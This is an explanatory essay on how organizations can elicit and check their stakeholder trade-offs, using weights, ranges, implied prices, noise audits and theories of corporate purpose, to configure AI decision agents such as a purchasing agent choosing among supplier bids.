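# Eliciting an Organization's Stakeholder Trade-offs to Configure AI Decision Agents

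## What a weight means and what an agent needs from it

A decision agent is an AI system that chooses among options and acts on the choice for an organization, such as by awarding a contract, setting a price or drawing up a staff rota. These choices usually help some stakeholders (the people with an interest in what the organization does) and harm others. A cheaper supplier saves the owners money but may leave customers waiting. The organization's trade-off between owners and customers is how much loss to one group it accepts for a given gain to the other, and many organizations have never written theirs down.

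Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the branch of operations research that studies how to state trade-offs and use them to make choices. It took its modern form in the 1960s as a method for human decision makers. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) still presents it as an aid to people who also use their own judgement, because a model rarely captures every nuance of a decision. A decision agent may operate without anyone exercising that judgement, in which case anything missing from the model has no effect on the decision.

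Agents with this kind of authority are already on the market. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, lets customers give a purchasing agent a budget, set rules about which purchases need a person's approval, and allow fully independent purchases in categories they choose (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). These settings limit what the agent may buy, but they do not determine which of two permitted products it should prefer. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that agents will take over small, frequent purchases while people stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. The contract in the example below is that large, so a cautious firm might have its agent recommend an award and leave the signature to a manager. The agent would need the same numbers whether it recommended the award or signed the contract itself.

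### Why a list of values is not enough

For example, a manufacturer might be choosing among three bids for a year's supply of a component. Its stated values are low cost, reliable delivery and low emissions. Bid A costs 1.08 million euros a year, with 9% of deliveries late and 2,100 tonnes of emissions. Bid B costs 1.20 million, with 4% late and 1,300 tonnes. Bid C costs 1.32 million, with 3% late and 600 tonnes.

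The list of values does not determine which option to choose, because A is best on cost and C is best on the other two. Putting the values in strict order does not help much either. A wins if cost comes first, C wins if anything else does, and B can never win, although many buyers would consider it the sensible compromise.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) define this situation in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. Given a set of principles and two options, there is consensus if at least one principle favours an option and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different options, and indifference if no principle favours either. Only consensus settles the choice. They took 21 principles for chatbots, had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two replies each principle favoured, and found conflict in 15 to 20% of the pairs in two public datasets. Better drafting can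 only help so much, because adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates conflict, while narrowing them does the reverse. Conflict is likely to be more common among shortlisted bids than among chatbot replies, because bids that are worse on every count have already been dropped.

When the principles don't settle a case, resolving it still takes a judgement. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that such judgements can enter the training of language models unnoticed, for example through annotators' instructions and tie-breaking rules. Different models then resolve the same conflict differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested twelve leading models of the time on more than 300,000 generated requests that set two legitimate values against each other. The models diverged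 substantially on over 70,000 of them. Some of this divergence is unsurprising, since the models came from four companies with different standards and the requests were designed to force a conflict. The more telling result is that five OpenAI models sharing one published specification also diverged widely, on about 26,000 requests. Even when all five answers complied with the specification, they could follow very different strategies.

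When a purchasing agent's instructions leave trade-offs unspecified, its choices can depend on things no buyer would list as values. The agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) were told to find a "good" product among eight. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.1% of the time when it appeared in the last position and about seven times as often when it appeared in the first. The size of this effect differed sharply between models, so a firm that switched models could change its suppliers unintentionally.

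### The additive model

To choose among the three bids on the manufacturer's behalf, the agent needs objectives, ranges, scores, weights and hard limits. An objective is something the organization wants more or less of, measured on a stated scale such as euros a year, the percentage of deliveries that arrive late, or tonnes of emissions a year. Its range runs from the worst level to the best level that the agent uses to score bids. A bid's score is its position on that range, from 0 at the worst end to 1 at the best. A weight is the share of total value that the organization gives to moving one objective from the worst to the best end of its range. A hard limit is a condition that a bid must meet whatever its other merits, for instance that the supplier is not under sanctions. The agent applies the hard limits first and scores only the bids that remain.

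The additive model then combines the scores:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here n is the number of objectives, xᵢ is a bid's level on objective i in that objective's own units, vᵢ is the function that turns this level into a score from 0 to 1, wᵢ is the weight on objective i, and V is the bid's overall value, also between 0 and 1. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) uses this form and also calls the weights "scaling constants". That name is less natural but in some ways better, since a weight converts a score on one objective into units of overall value. The additive model is standard in the field, even for very large problems. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) cites a US Air Force study that used it to compare 43 system concepts on 134 attributes.

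The manufacturer scores each criterion linearly from worst to best: cost from 1.4 million to 1.0 million euros, late deliveries from 12% to 2%, and emissions from 2,500 to 500 tonnes. Bid A's cost score, for example, is (1.4 − 1.08) / (1.4 − 1.0) = 0.80. The weights are 0.50 on cost, 0.30 on late deliveries and 0.20 on emissions.

| Bid | Cost (score) | Late deliveries (score) | Emissions (score) | V |
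|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1.08m (0.80) | 9% (0.30) | 2,100 t (0.20) | 0.53 |
| B | €1.20m (0.50) | 4% (0.80) | 1,300 t (0.60) | 0.61 |
| C | €1.32m (0.20) | 3% (0.90) | 600 t (0.95) | 0.56 |

B wins under these weights, but A would win with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and C would win with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. All three sets put cost first, punctuality second and emissions third, so an organization that has agreed only on that order has not yet ruled out any of the three bids.

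### Implied prices

V has no unit, which makes it hard to argue about. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much an organization must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. The weights and ranges above imply such rates. The cost range spans 400,000 euros and has a weight of 0.50, so each euro saved adds 0.50 / 400,000 = 0.00000125 to V. Reducing lateness by one percentage point adds 0.30 / 10 = 0.03, so the manufacturer will pay up to 0.03 / 0.00000125 = 24,000 euros a year for that reduction. Cutting emissions by one tonne adds 0.20 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which is worth 80 euros.

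The implied price of one unit of objective i is (wᵢ / Rᵢ) / (w / R), where wᵢ is the objective's weight, Rᵢ is the length of its range, and w and R are the weight and range length for cost.

A production manager may have no opinion on whether punctuality deserves a weight of 0.30, but can say whether a point of lateness costs the factory more than 24,000 euros a year in stoppages and overtime. The manager can check the award in the same terms. B costs 120,000 euros more than A, but its lateness is five points lower (worth 120,000 euros) and its emissions are 800 tonnes lower (worth 64,000 euros), so B is ahead by 64,000 euros. C costs 120,000 euros more than B and adds only 80,000 euros in benefits. V measures only these differences. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 0.61 against 0.53 does not mean "15% better".

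The Government Analysis Function keeps cost out of the weights, partly to protect the cost estimates and partly to stay consistent with cost–benefit analysis. It compares each option's total benefit with its cost at the end. Without cost, the other two weights become 0.60 and 0.40, and the bids have benefits of 0.26, 0.72 and 0.92. Somebody must still decide what a unit of benefit is worth in money. If the whole range of benefit is worth 400,000 euros, the figure that matches the original weights, B wins again by the same margins. A committee may well find this approach useful because it leaves the question of money to the end, when everyone can see what is at stake, but an agent that awards the contract itself needs the figure beforehand.

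### Why a weight means nothing without its range

Suppose an analyst decides that the manufacturer would never pay more than 1.2 million euros and resets the cost range to 1.0–1.2 million. The weights stay at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Each euro saved now adds 0.50 / 200,000 to V, twice as much as before. The implied price of a point of lateness therefore falls from 24,000 to 12,000 euros, and that of a tonne of emissions from 80 to 40 euros, though nobody chose to change either price. On the new range, A scores 0.60 on cost and B scores 0. Their overall values become 0.43 and 0.36, so the contract goes to A.

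To correct this, the weight on cost has to shrink in proportion to its range. Halving it gives weights of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.333, 0.400 and 0.267. These weights restore the prices of 24,000 and 80 euros, and B beats A again, by 0.48 to 0.37. (C, at 1.32 million, is now outside the range. If 1.2 million is a hard limit, C drops out; otherwise its cost score is −0.60 and it comes second with 0.41.) A firm that compared the two sets of weights would think it had cut the weight on cost from half of the decision to a third, although its trade-offs have not changed.

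Ranges can also shift without an analyst's involvement. Some scoring schemes set the ends of each range at the best and worst offers received, which the Government Analysis Function calls a local scale. With the three bids above and the original weights, a local scale prices lateness at 24,000 euros a point and emissions at 64 euros a tonne, and B wins. If a fourth bidder asks for 1.56 million euros, with lateness and emissions within the existing ranges, the cost range doubles and so do both prices. The contract then passes from B to C because of a bid that had no chance of winning. An agent that rescales automatically at every tender would routinely change its trade-offs in this way.

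Weights usually go wrong because people treat them as measures of importance. Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that weights depend on both importance and the variation in the range, but many analysts assess them on importance alone. A British government supplement, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyers, but it should carry little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe.

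Experiments suggest that the mistake is hard to avoid. In two experiments in Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), weights from direct questions about importance did not respond to changes in the range. Weights adjusted more when people had to compare moves from the worst to the best level, or trade one objective against another, but still less than the theory requires. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber had already found too little adjustment with two other methods. A weight should therefore always be stored with its range, and it is safer still to store the implied prices and recompute the weights whenever a range changes.

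### What adding up assumes

The additive model assumes that objectives do not interact. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call failing to find independent criteria a serious trap for the unwary analyst. Sun and colleagues formally state the two conditions that matter. Under mutual preferential independence, the trade-off between some objectives does not depend on the levels of the rest, so the manufacturer would pay 24,000 euros for a point of punctuality whether emissions were high or low. Under difference independence, the gap in value between two levels of an objective, say 9% late and 4% late, stays the same whatever the levels of the others.

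These conditions seem reasonable for the three objectives in the example. They would fail if the manufacturer added a fourth, the number of days of spare stock a supplier holds near the factory. A late lorry is only a nuisance when there are thirty days of stock but stops the production line when there is one, so how much lateness matters would depend on the stock. The Government Analysis Function suggests a practical test. If people asked for a trade-off say "it depends" and name another objective, the objectives probably need redefining.

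Straight-line scoring is a further assumption that the additive model does not require. In the guide's example of a crisis call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points out of 100, and going from 180 to 200 is worth about 10. When scores curve like this, an implied price holds only near the level at which it was calculated.

Some economists prefer a formula in which the price varies by design. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, apply one to an AI manager whose decisions affect four groups:

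U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

U is the value of an outcome to the firm. W₁ to W₄ are the welfare of shareholders (profit), employees (pay above the least they would accept), consumers (what they would have paid beyond the actual price) and society (benefits to outsiders). Each θ is a positive weight on one group's welfare, and ρ sets how easily one group's gain can offset another's loss. Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, and the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1.

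At ρ = 1 the formula is additive, and an extra euro for employees is always worth the same amount of profit. Below 1, its worth also depends on how much each group already has, and equals (θ₂ / θ₁) × (W₁ / W₂)^(1 − ρ) euros of profit. With equal weights and shareholders four times as well off as employees, the extra euro is worth 1 euro of profit at ρ = 1, 2 euros at ρ = 0.5 and 4 euros as ρ approaches 0. Foster and Rawski chose this form because it lets a firm heavily penalize profit that leaves employees worse off or customers less safe.

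With ρ between 0 and 1, this kind of penalty still lets a large enough profit make up for employees who get nothing, so a firm that wants to guarantee them a minimum level of welfare also needs a hard limit. Foster and Rawski restrict ρ to zero or more. This excludes the negative values that would protect the worst-off group most strongly, and allows values above 1, which favour lopsided outcomes. The formula also fails when a firm makes a loss, because a negative profit has no real square root.

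Changing ρ can change a ranking even when the weights stay the same. If the three bids' scores stand in for the welfare of three groups, and ρ approaches 0, B still comes first with 0.60, but A (0.45) overtakes C (0.43) because C's poor score on cost now lowers its overall score more. An organization that adopts this form must also choose ρ, and its managers will probably have weaker intuitions about ρ than about euros per tonne.

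### Weights on objectives and weights on people

The weight θ₂ applies to an objective, employee welfare, and does not measure how much say employees have. A board could set it high without consulting any employees. The influence weight is a separate quantity that sets how much one stakeholder's judgement counts when the organization combines several people's views.

Suppose the manufacturer's weights came from two people. The head of finance wanted 0.60 on cost, 0.30 on late deliveries and 0.10 on emissions; the head of sustainability wanted 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. A plain average, which gives each person an influence weight of one half, produces the example's weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If finance had an influence weight of three quarters, the weights would be 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the implied price of a tonne of emissions would fall from 80 euros to about 55. The price would fall even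 though neither person had changed their mind about emissions, and someone reading only the agent's settings could not tell whether influence or opinions had changed.

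## Checking whether the organization has consistent trade-offs

In the purchasing example, the heads of finance and sustainability each had a set of weights ready, but real managers may not. They will probably supply some if an analyst asks, but those weights may match neither how the organization decides now nor how it wants to decide. The weights are therefore worth checking before an agent acts on them.

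The check covers three separate questions: whether members agree with one another, whether similar cases get similar decisions, and whether decisions match the organization's stated priorities. If the head of finance signs every contract, the manufacturer's awards may be consistent even though the head of sustainability disagrees with half of them. Buyers who all put the same price on a tonne of emissions may still treat identical bids differently when they are tired or rushed. And a firm whose buyers agree and decide consistently may always take the cheapest bid while its annual report lists emissions as the top priority. An agent with fixed weights would help when buyers are tired or rushed, but it cannot settle a dispute between two department heads, and somebody still has to decide whether to change the buying or the annual report.

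### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and bargain over what the firm will do. They rejected the view, common among economists, of a firm as a single actor with a single goal, usually profit. The bargaining rarely sets a rate for trading one group's interests against another's. Much of the conflict remains unresolved while the firm keeps operating, which Cyert and March called the quasi-resolution of conflict.

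It does so partly by dividing problems among departments, so that purchasing worries about price and production worries about stoppages. It also looks for options that are good enough on every count, without asking which is best overall. The manufacturer might accept any bid under 1.25 million euros with at most 5% of deliveries late and at most 1,500 tonnes of emissions. Only B passes, so the manufacturer can choose it without deciding how much a tonne of emissions is worth. A firm that always decided like this would have hard limits and no weights. Finally, the firm attends to goals one after another. In Cyert and March's example, a company under pressure to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers is likely to do first one and then the other.

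Sequential attention makes it particularly hard to find weights for an agent. Suppose late deliveries stop the production line in March, and for the next few tenders the manufacturer pays up to 40,000 euros for each point of punctuality. By September the purchasing department is over budget and pays no more than 10,000. The two prices never come up in the same meeting, so nobody has to justify the difference. An analyst who inferred a single price from the year's awards might get 25,000 euros, a figure the manufacturer didn't use in any of them.

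This way of working spares people arguments they might never finish, and each group can expect its turn. A written price per tonne removes that expectation, because whoever loses by it can see that they will lose every time. Elicitation may therefore start a conflict that the firm had avoided.

### How far executives of one firm disagree

Some of the most direct evidence on disagreement comes from studies of risk. A manager considering a risky investment weighs a higher average return against the danger of a loss. This trade-off is not between stakeholders, but researchers have asked many people in one company the same questions about it, so their answers can be compared.

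The usual tool is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number such that a person prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, notes that managers' utilities often vary considerably even within one firm, and cites studies by Swalm (1966) and Spetzler (1968). Swalm studied about 100 executives. Spetzler interviewed 36 at one large company, given the pseudonym "Gamma Industrial", and asked each about 40 hypothetical investments, half costing $3 million and half $50 million. Each investment had a stated gain if it succeeded and a stated loss if it failed. Spetzler varied the chance of success until the executive was indifferent between investing and not investing. The executives were asked to recommend a policy for the company rather than describe their own current habits.

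In one of these cases, Gamma stood to gain 30 million dollars or lose 25 million, so it would break even on average with a 45% chance of success. The chance that executives required ranged from close to 45% up to 95%, although they had been making decisions together for years. They also disagreed more when the stakes were higher. Their answers differed from the mean by an average of 8 to 12 percentage points on the smaller investments and 12 to 17 points on the larger ones.

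Differences of this size can decide whether a project goes ahead. Smith gives a standard approximation for the certainty equivalent (CE), the sure sum that a person would accept in place of a gamble:

CE ≈ μ − σ² / 2ρ

Here μ is the gamble's average payoff, σ² is its variance and ρ is the person's risk tolerance, which is roughly the sum r at which they would be indifferent between taking and refusing an even bet to win r or lose r/2. Suppose a project has an average gain of 1 million dollars and a standard deviation of 4 million. A manager with a risk tolerance of 5 million values it at 1 − 16/10 = −0.6 million and rejects it. A colleague with a tolerance of 20 million values it at 1 − 16/40 = 0.6 million and accepts it. Some decision analysts therefore propose that the firm declare one utility function for everybody, which employees and shareholders accept by joining. Smith calls this the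 subscription model. Managers can apply it only after the firm has settled on a function.

There is some reason to doubt that the interviews measured definite preferences. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* concludes that managers do show risk preferences but are quite insensitive to estimates of probability. Spetzler asked for exactly such estimates, so part of the spread in answers may reflect unfamiliarity with the task. But when Spetzler interviewed the seven top executives again about six months later, their answers were quite consistent with their earlier ones. The middle managers' answers had moved towards the average after they read a report of everyone's responses. The top executives therefore seem to have held real and differing views, while the middle managers may have been waiting to be told the policy.

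### Similar cases, different decisions

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses the term "system noise" for unwanted variability among judgements that should be the same, such as the sentences different judges give in identical cases. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, he distinguished this from noise within one person, who may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a noise audit, which measures how much professionals' judgements vary when they assess the same cases independently. The audit can be run without knowing the right answers. The researchers ran audits at two financial services organizations. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one organization and 50 at the other spent around half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four cases. The employees did not know that the study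 was about reliability. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their two figures by the average of the two, so judgements of $600 and $1,000 give 400 / 800, or 50%.

Executives expected differences of 5 to 10%. The averages were 48% at one organization and 60% at the other. Experience did little to reduce them, with averages of 46% and 62% among people with at least five years in the job. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later reported similar results from an insurer in their book, also called *Noise* (2021). According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim. The median expectation among 828 senior executives in various industries was 10%.

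These audits show that similar cases get different decisions, but not why. An underwriter who quotes a high premium may expect more claims than a colleague does, or may care more about avoiding a loss than about keeping the customer. Only the second is a difference in trade-offs. To isolate it, an audit has to state the facts that people would otherwise estimate. If the file for bid B lists an expected late-delivery rate of 4%, and two buyers who accept that figure still choose differently, they must be weighing punctuality differently, unless one of them has made a mistake.

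The distinction also limits how far the proposed remedy applies. Kahneman and colleagues point out that a formula always gives the same output for the same input, and that a simple rule with equal weights on six to eight sensible variables often predicts about as well as a statistical model. Such a rule works for loan defaults because each borrower eventually defaults or repays, so there is an outcome the rule can predict approximately. No later event will show what a tonne of emissions was worth to the manufacturer. Equal weights on cost, lateness and emissions would make the awards consistent, but would impose a trade-off that nobody had chosen.

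### Stated priorities and actual decisions

Some firms have written down their priorities in a balanced scorecard, which sets financial results beside measures of customers, internal processes and learning so that managers do not judge a unit on profit alone. Accounting researchers have used scorecards to see whether people follow the written priorities.

In an experiment by Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio, published in 2000 as *The Balanced Scorecard*, 58 business students played a senior executive evaluating two divisions of a clothing company. Each division had 16 measures, half common to both divisions and half unique to its own line of business. Lipe and Salterio varied which division did better on each kind of measure, and found that only the common ones affected the evaluations. The students were not experienced executives, and a task this short may encourage shortcuts. But ignoring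 the unique measures is a natural shortcut, since it is much easier to compare two units on a measure they share. A buyer might well ignore emissions for the same reason if only two of the three bidders had reported them.

In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer examined real bonuses at a large financial services firm. The firm had introduced a scorecard for its branch managers and let their superiors decide how to weight the measures. The superiors put most of the weight on financial results, brought in factors that were not on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from quarter to quarter. Departing from official measures can be justified when decision-makers know something the measures miss, but that defence is weak here because the superiors also ignored measures that predicted future financial performance.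 Many branch managers complained of favouritism and uncertainty, and the firm eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based on revenue alone, which was consistent but lacked the balance the scorecard was supposed to provide.

The same people can approve of one policy and follow another. Gamma's top executives mostly told Spetzler that, for gains or losses of up to about $300,000, the company should go by the average return and pay almost no attention to risk. When they then looked at how the company treated such investments, they concluded that it was considerably more cautious than that.

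### A utility function for the whole organization

Cyert and March thought the idea of an organizational goal contradicted their picture of the organization as a coalition. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) tries to reconcile the two by showing how to calculate a single utility function for an organization from its members' utilities and the rule by which it approves projects. Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule meets a certain set of reasonable conditions, does not prevent this, because the paper describes the rule in use rather than looking for an ideal one.

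Suppose member i has a utility uᵢ(x) for a project with outcome x, and approves it if this utility plus a random error is above zero. The error represents the noise in anyone's judgement. The function F turns a utility into a probability of approval, F(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), so that a utility of 0 means an even chance and a utility of 5 means approval more than 99% of the time. G then combines the members' probabilities according to the approval rule. If both of two members must agree, G multiplies their probabilities; if one approval is enough, it gives the chance that at least one of them approves. Finally, F⁻¹ turns the combined probability back into a utility, namely the one that would lead a single person to approve projects equally often. For N members the whole calculation is:

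U(x) = F⁻¹(G(F(u₁(x)), …, F(u_N(x))))

Under unanimity with two members, U stays close to the lowest of u_A, u_B and u_A + u_B. If either member can approve alone, a rule Csaszar and Eklund call polyarchy, U stays close to the highest of the three.

In their main example, u_A = 5 + x and u_B = −5 + 3x, and the organization faces an even bet on winning or losing 10. If it loses, the members' utilities are −5 and −35, which sum to −40. If it wins, they are 15 and 25, which sum to 40. Under unanimity, the bet therefore has an expected utility of (−40 + 15) / 2 = −12.5, equivalent to a sure loss of 2.5. Under polyarchy, its expected utility is (−5 + 40) / 2 = 17.5, equivalent to a sure gain of 4.4. To accept the bet, the organization would need a 73% chance of winning under unanimity and 11% under polyarchy.

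Both members have straight-line utilities, so either of them alone would value the even bet at zero. The caution and the boldness come entirely from the approval rule. If the manufacturer used to require two signatures on a contract and now requires one, the trade-offs inferred from its decisions may change even though nobody's opinions have.

An organization's members would not necessarily endorse a function that summarizes its choices. Suppose the chance of winning is 65%. A's expected utility is then 8 and B's is 4, so both would vote for the bet. The unanimity function gives the bet a value of 0.65 × 15 − 0.35 × 40 = −4.25, so an agent using it would refuse a bet that both members want. This happens because Csaszar and Eklund derive the function from votes on single outcomes and then average it over the bet's outcomes as though it belonged to one person, whereas members who vote on the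 bet itself average their own utilities before voting. Refusing the bet violates Smith's minimum condition for acting in shareholders' interests, which is that the firm should prefer an option if some shareholders prefer it and none prefers the alternative.

The approach is more persuasive as a warning about procedure, especially where members want opposite things. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction prefers to hire theoreticians and the other empiricists. If both must agree, only candidates near the middle have a realistic chance, and the department approves even the most acceptable of them only about 20% of the time. If either faction can hire on its own, candidates at the extremes are the most likely to be hired. By the same logic, giving finance and sustainability a veto each would favour compromise bids such as B, and would sometimes leave the manufacturer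 without a supplier. Csaszar and Eklund add that a firm should choose an AI system's utility function together with its role, since an agent whose approval is necessary has a very different effect from one whose approval is sufficient.

### Preferences that form under questioning

As discussed so far, people's trade-offs differ or go unused. A more fundamental problem is that people may often have no trade-off until somebody asks for one.

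The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. One of their bets gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet from such a pair but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each separately. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. It is hard to say which bet these people preferred, because their answer depended on whether they were choosing between the bets or pricing them.

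Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form their preferences while answering a question, based on whatever the question makes prominent. Asking people to price a gamble draws their attention to the amounts of money, while asking them to choose between gambles draws it more to the chance of winning. If that also holds for suppliers, the production manager has no price in mind for a point of lateness before the analyst asks, and the analyst's method helps determine it. The finding that weights barely respond to changes in the range fits this view rather well.

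Elicitation can still be useful when executives construct a trade-off during the process, because they can consider it carefully as they do so. Two companies show how this may happen. At Gamma, the seven top executives met twice, about five months apart, to agree on a risk policy. Only one of them had been risk-neutral on investments of 300,000 dollars. This executive argued that the company had ample funds and made enough small investments for gains and losses to even out, and the group adopted risk neutrality at that level. For investments of 5 million dollars, it chose another member's policy, which was also bolder than the average. Averaging the seven executives' interview answers would not have produced either policy. The executives treated their choice as provisional, though, and decided not to announce it to middle management yet.

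*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a smoother case at the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde. Its planning committee had weighted twelve objectives in 1972 without considering their ranges. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firm's affiliates, replaced these weights with explicit trade-offs. For example, Nair judged that raising retained earnings from nothing to 3% of fees was worth as much as raising the retirement plan's annual growth from nothing to 30%. Nair then put the same questions to the other committee members, and after minor changes they had what Keeney calls a consensus utility function.

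Some of the answers clearly took shape during the process. Nair had to say what chance of getting the best level on every objective, rather than the worst on every objective, would be as good as a guarantee of the best retained earnings and the worst of everything else. The answer was 75% when the levels described a single year and 67% when they described a three-year average. A good year's earnings can repair other problems the year after, but that helps less if the company has to wait three years. Agreement was probably also easier than it would be elsewhere, because all of Woodward-Clyde's shareholders were senior professionals in the business. Even so, the board used the function to help its officers discuss decisions and did not intend to let it make them.

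### Running the check

An organization can test itself with a small noise audit that measures trade-offs. It should give the same cases, with every relevant fact stated, to several people who make or approve the decisions the agent will take over, and have them answer separately. For the manufacturer, one case could describe two bids that differ only in price and lateness. Each person names the highest price at which they would still choose the more punctual supplier. If the rival bids 1.20 million euros with 9% of deliveries late, and someone would pay up to 1.32 million for a supplier with 4% late, the implied price is 120,000 / 5 = 24,000 euros per percentage point of late deliveries. A second case does the same for emissions.

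The same people should answer again some weeks later, with different figures so that they cannot repeat their earlier answers. At least one question should ask for a choice between two complete bids instead of a price, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants gave prices that contradicted their choices. Suppose four people give the following answers, from which the analyst works out which of the three original bids each person should prefer.

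| | Lateness, € per point (first / repeat) | Emissions, € per tonne (first / repeat) | Preferred bid (first / repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of finance | 20,000 / 22,000 | 33 / 30 | B / B |
| Head of sustainability | 30,000 / 28,000 | 150 / 160 | C / C |
| Production manager | 40,000 / 38,000 | 40 / 45 | B / B |
| Purchasing manager | 22,000 / 21,000 | 10 / 90 | A / B |

An organization can calculate Kahneman and colleagues' index from these prices, but the index does not identify which differences matter. The finance head and the production manager are 67% apart on lateness in the first round, yet they would choose the same bid. At 24,000 euros a point, B wins at any emissions price between zero and about 137 euros a tonne, so even a large disagreement within that range would not change the winner of this tender, though it might change the winner of another. The cases should therefore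 include some in which the prices people are likely to give lead to different winners.

The analyst should also compare the answers with past contract awards. If everyone says that avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth 80 euros, but the manufacturer has repeatedly turned down reductions at 30 euros a tonne, an agent that uses 80 will change what the manufacturer buys. Managers may want that change, but they should know about it before the first contract goes to a new supplier.

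If people's prices are steady and lead to the same awards, as with the finance head and the production manager, the organization can elicit its weights carefully. The heads of finance and sustainability also have steady prices, but they want different suppliers. More precise questions would measure their disagreement more precisely without resolving it, so the manufacturer needs to negotiate a policy, as Gamma's executives did. The negotiated policy may not be halfway between their positions.

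The price the purchasing manager put on a tonne of emissions rose ninefold between the two rounds, and the preferred bid changed with it. The manager may not have thought about emissions before, so a longer session that spells out the consequences might produce a more lasting answer. If a third round still gives a different winner, or if the manager keeps saying that the choice depends on something not recorded in the bid files, a person should continue to make the award for now. The agent can still apply the hard limits and compare the remaining bids on price, punctuality and emissions.

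## Deciding who may set the weights

B wins the contract if the head of finance alone sets the agent's weights, and C wins if the head of sustainability does. Deciding who sets the weights can therefore amount to choosing the supplier, so the manufacturer should decide this before an analyst interviews anyone. After the interviews, everyone will know whose answers favour which bid, and any argument about who should set the weights will be about who should win the contract.

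Theories of corporate purpose, which concern whose interests a company should serve, differ less about lateness than about emissions. A late delivery costs the manufacturer money in stoppages and overtime, so its price is mostly a question of fact. A tonne of a supplier's emissions mainly harms people outside the company, so what the manufacturer should pay to avoid it depends on whether those people's interests count and who may decide that.

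### Spending the owners' money

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for letting owners decide. He argues that executives are the owners' employees and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require is therefore spending other people's money. Friedman compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he considers a job for governments because elections and courts control them. He adds that executives aren't chosen for their knowledge of social problems.

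On this view, avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth only what it earns or saves the manufacturer. Suppose it earns and saves nothing, and each point of lateness costs 20,000 euros. B costs 120,000 euros more than A, but its better punctuality is worth only 100,000 euros. A manager who chooses B for its lower emissions therefore spends 20,000 euros of the owners' money on reducing emissions.

But what owners want is an empirical question, and Friedman allows for exceptions. The founders of a hospital may want it to provide a service, and a sole proprietor may give up profit for any cause. If one family owned the manufacturer and wanted to pay 80 euros a tonne, Friedman would have no objection. His argument is about who may authorize the spending, and it doesn't show that the price should be zero.

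The comparison with taxation also applies in part to choosing A over C. That choice adds 1,500 tonnes of emissions a year, and the people they harm did not agree to it either. Friedman would leave the harm to the government, which is a good answer only where the government already charges polluters for it.

### A single objective

Michael Jensen, another economist, reached a similar conclusion from a concern about accountability. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001, he proposed that managers resolve trade-offs among stakeholders by asking what most increases the firm's long-run value. A manager told to serve several goals, with no rate of exchange between them, can defend almost any decision, citing cost to justify option A or emissions to justify option C. Nobody can then show that the manager did badly. Jensen likewise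 criticized the balanced scorecard for giving managers many measures but no overall score.

Explicit weights meet this demand. The overall value V is a single objective, and an auditor can check whether the agent chose the bid with the highest V. But the finance head's weights and the sustainability head's weights each produce a single objective, so the demand does not determine whose weights to use. It also makes only the agent accountable, even though whoever chose the weights may have chosen badly.

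Jensen's step from "one objective" to "long-run value" also requires the premise that society does best when each firm maximizes its value. Jensen accepted that this fails when a firm has monopoly power or harms outsiders without paying for it, and left those problems to governments. Emissions are a textbook case of such harm, so the argument is weakest for the price put on emissions, which is where the manufacturer is divided.

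### What shareholders want besides money

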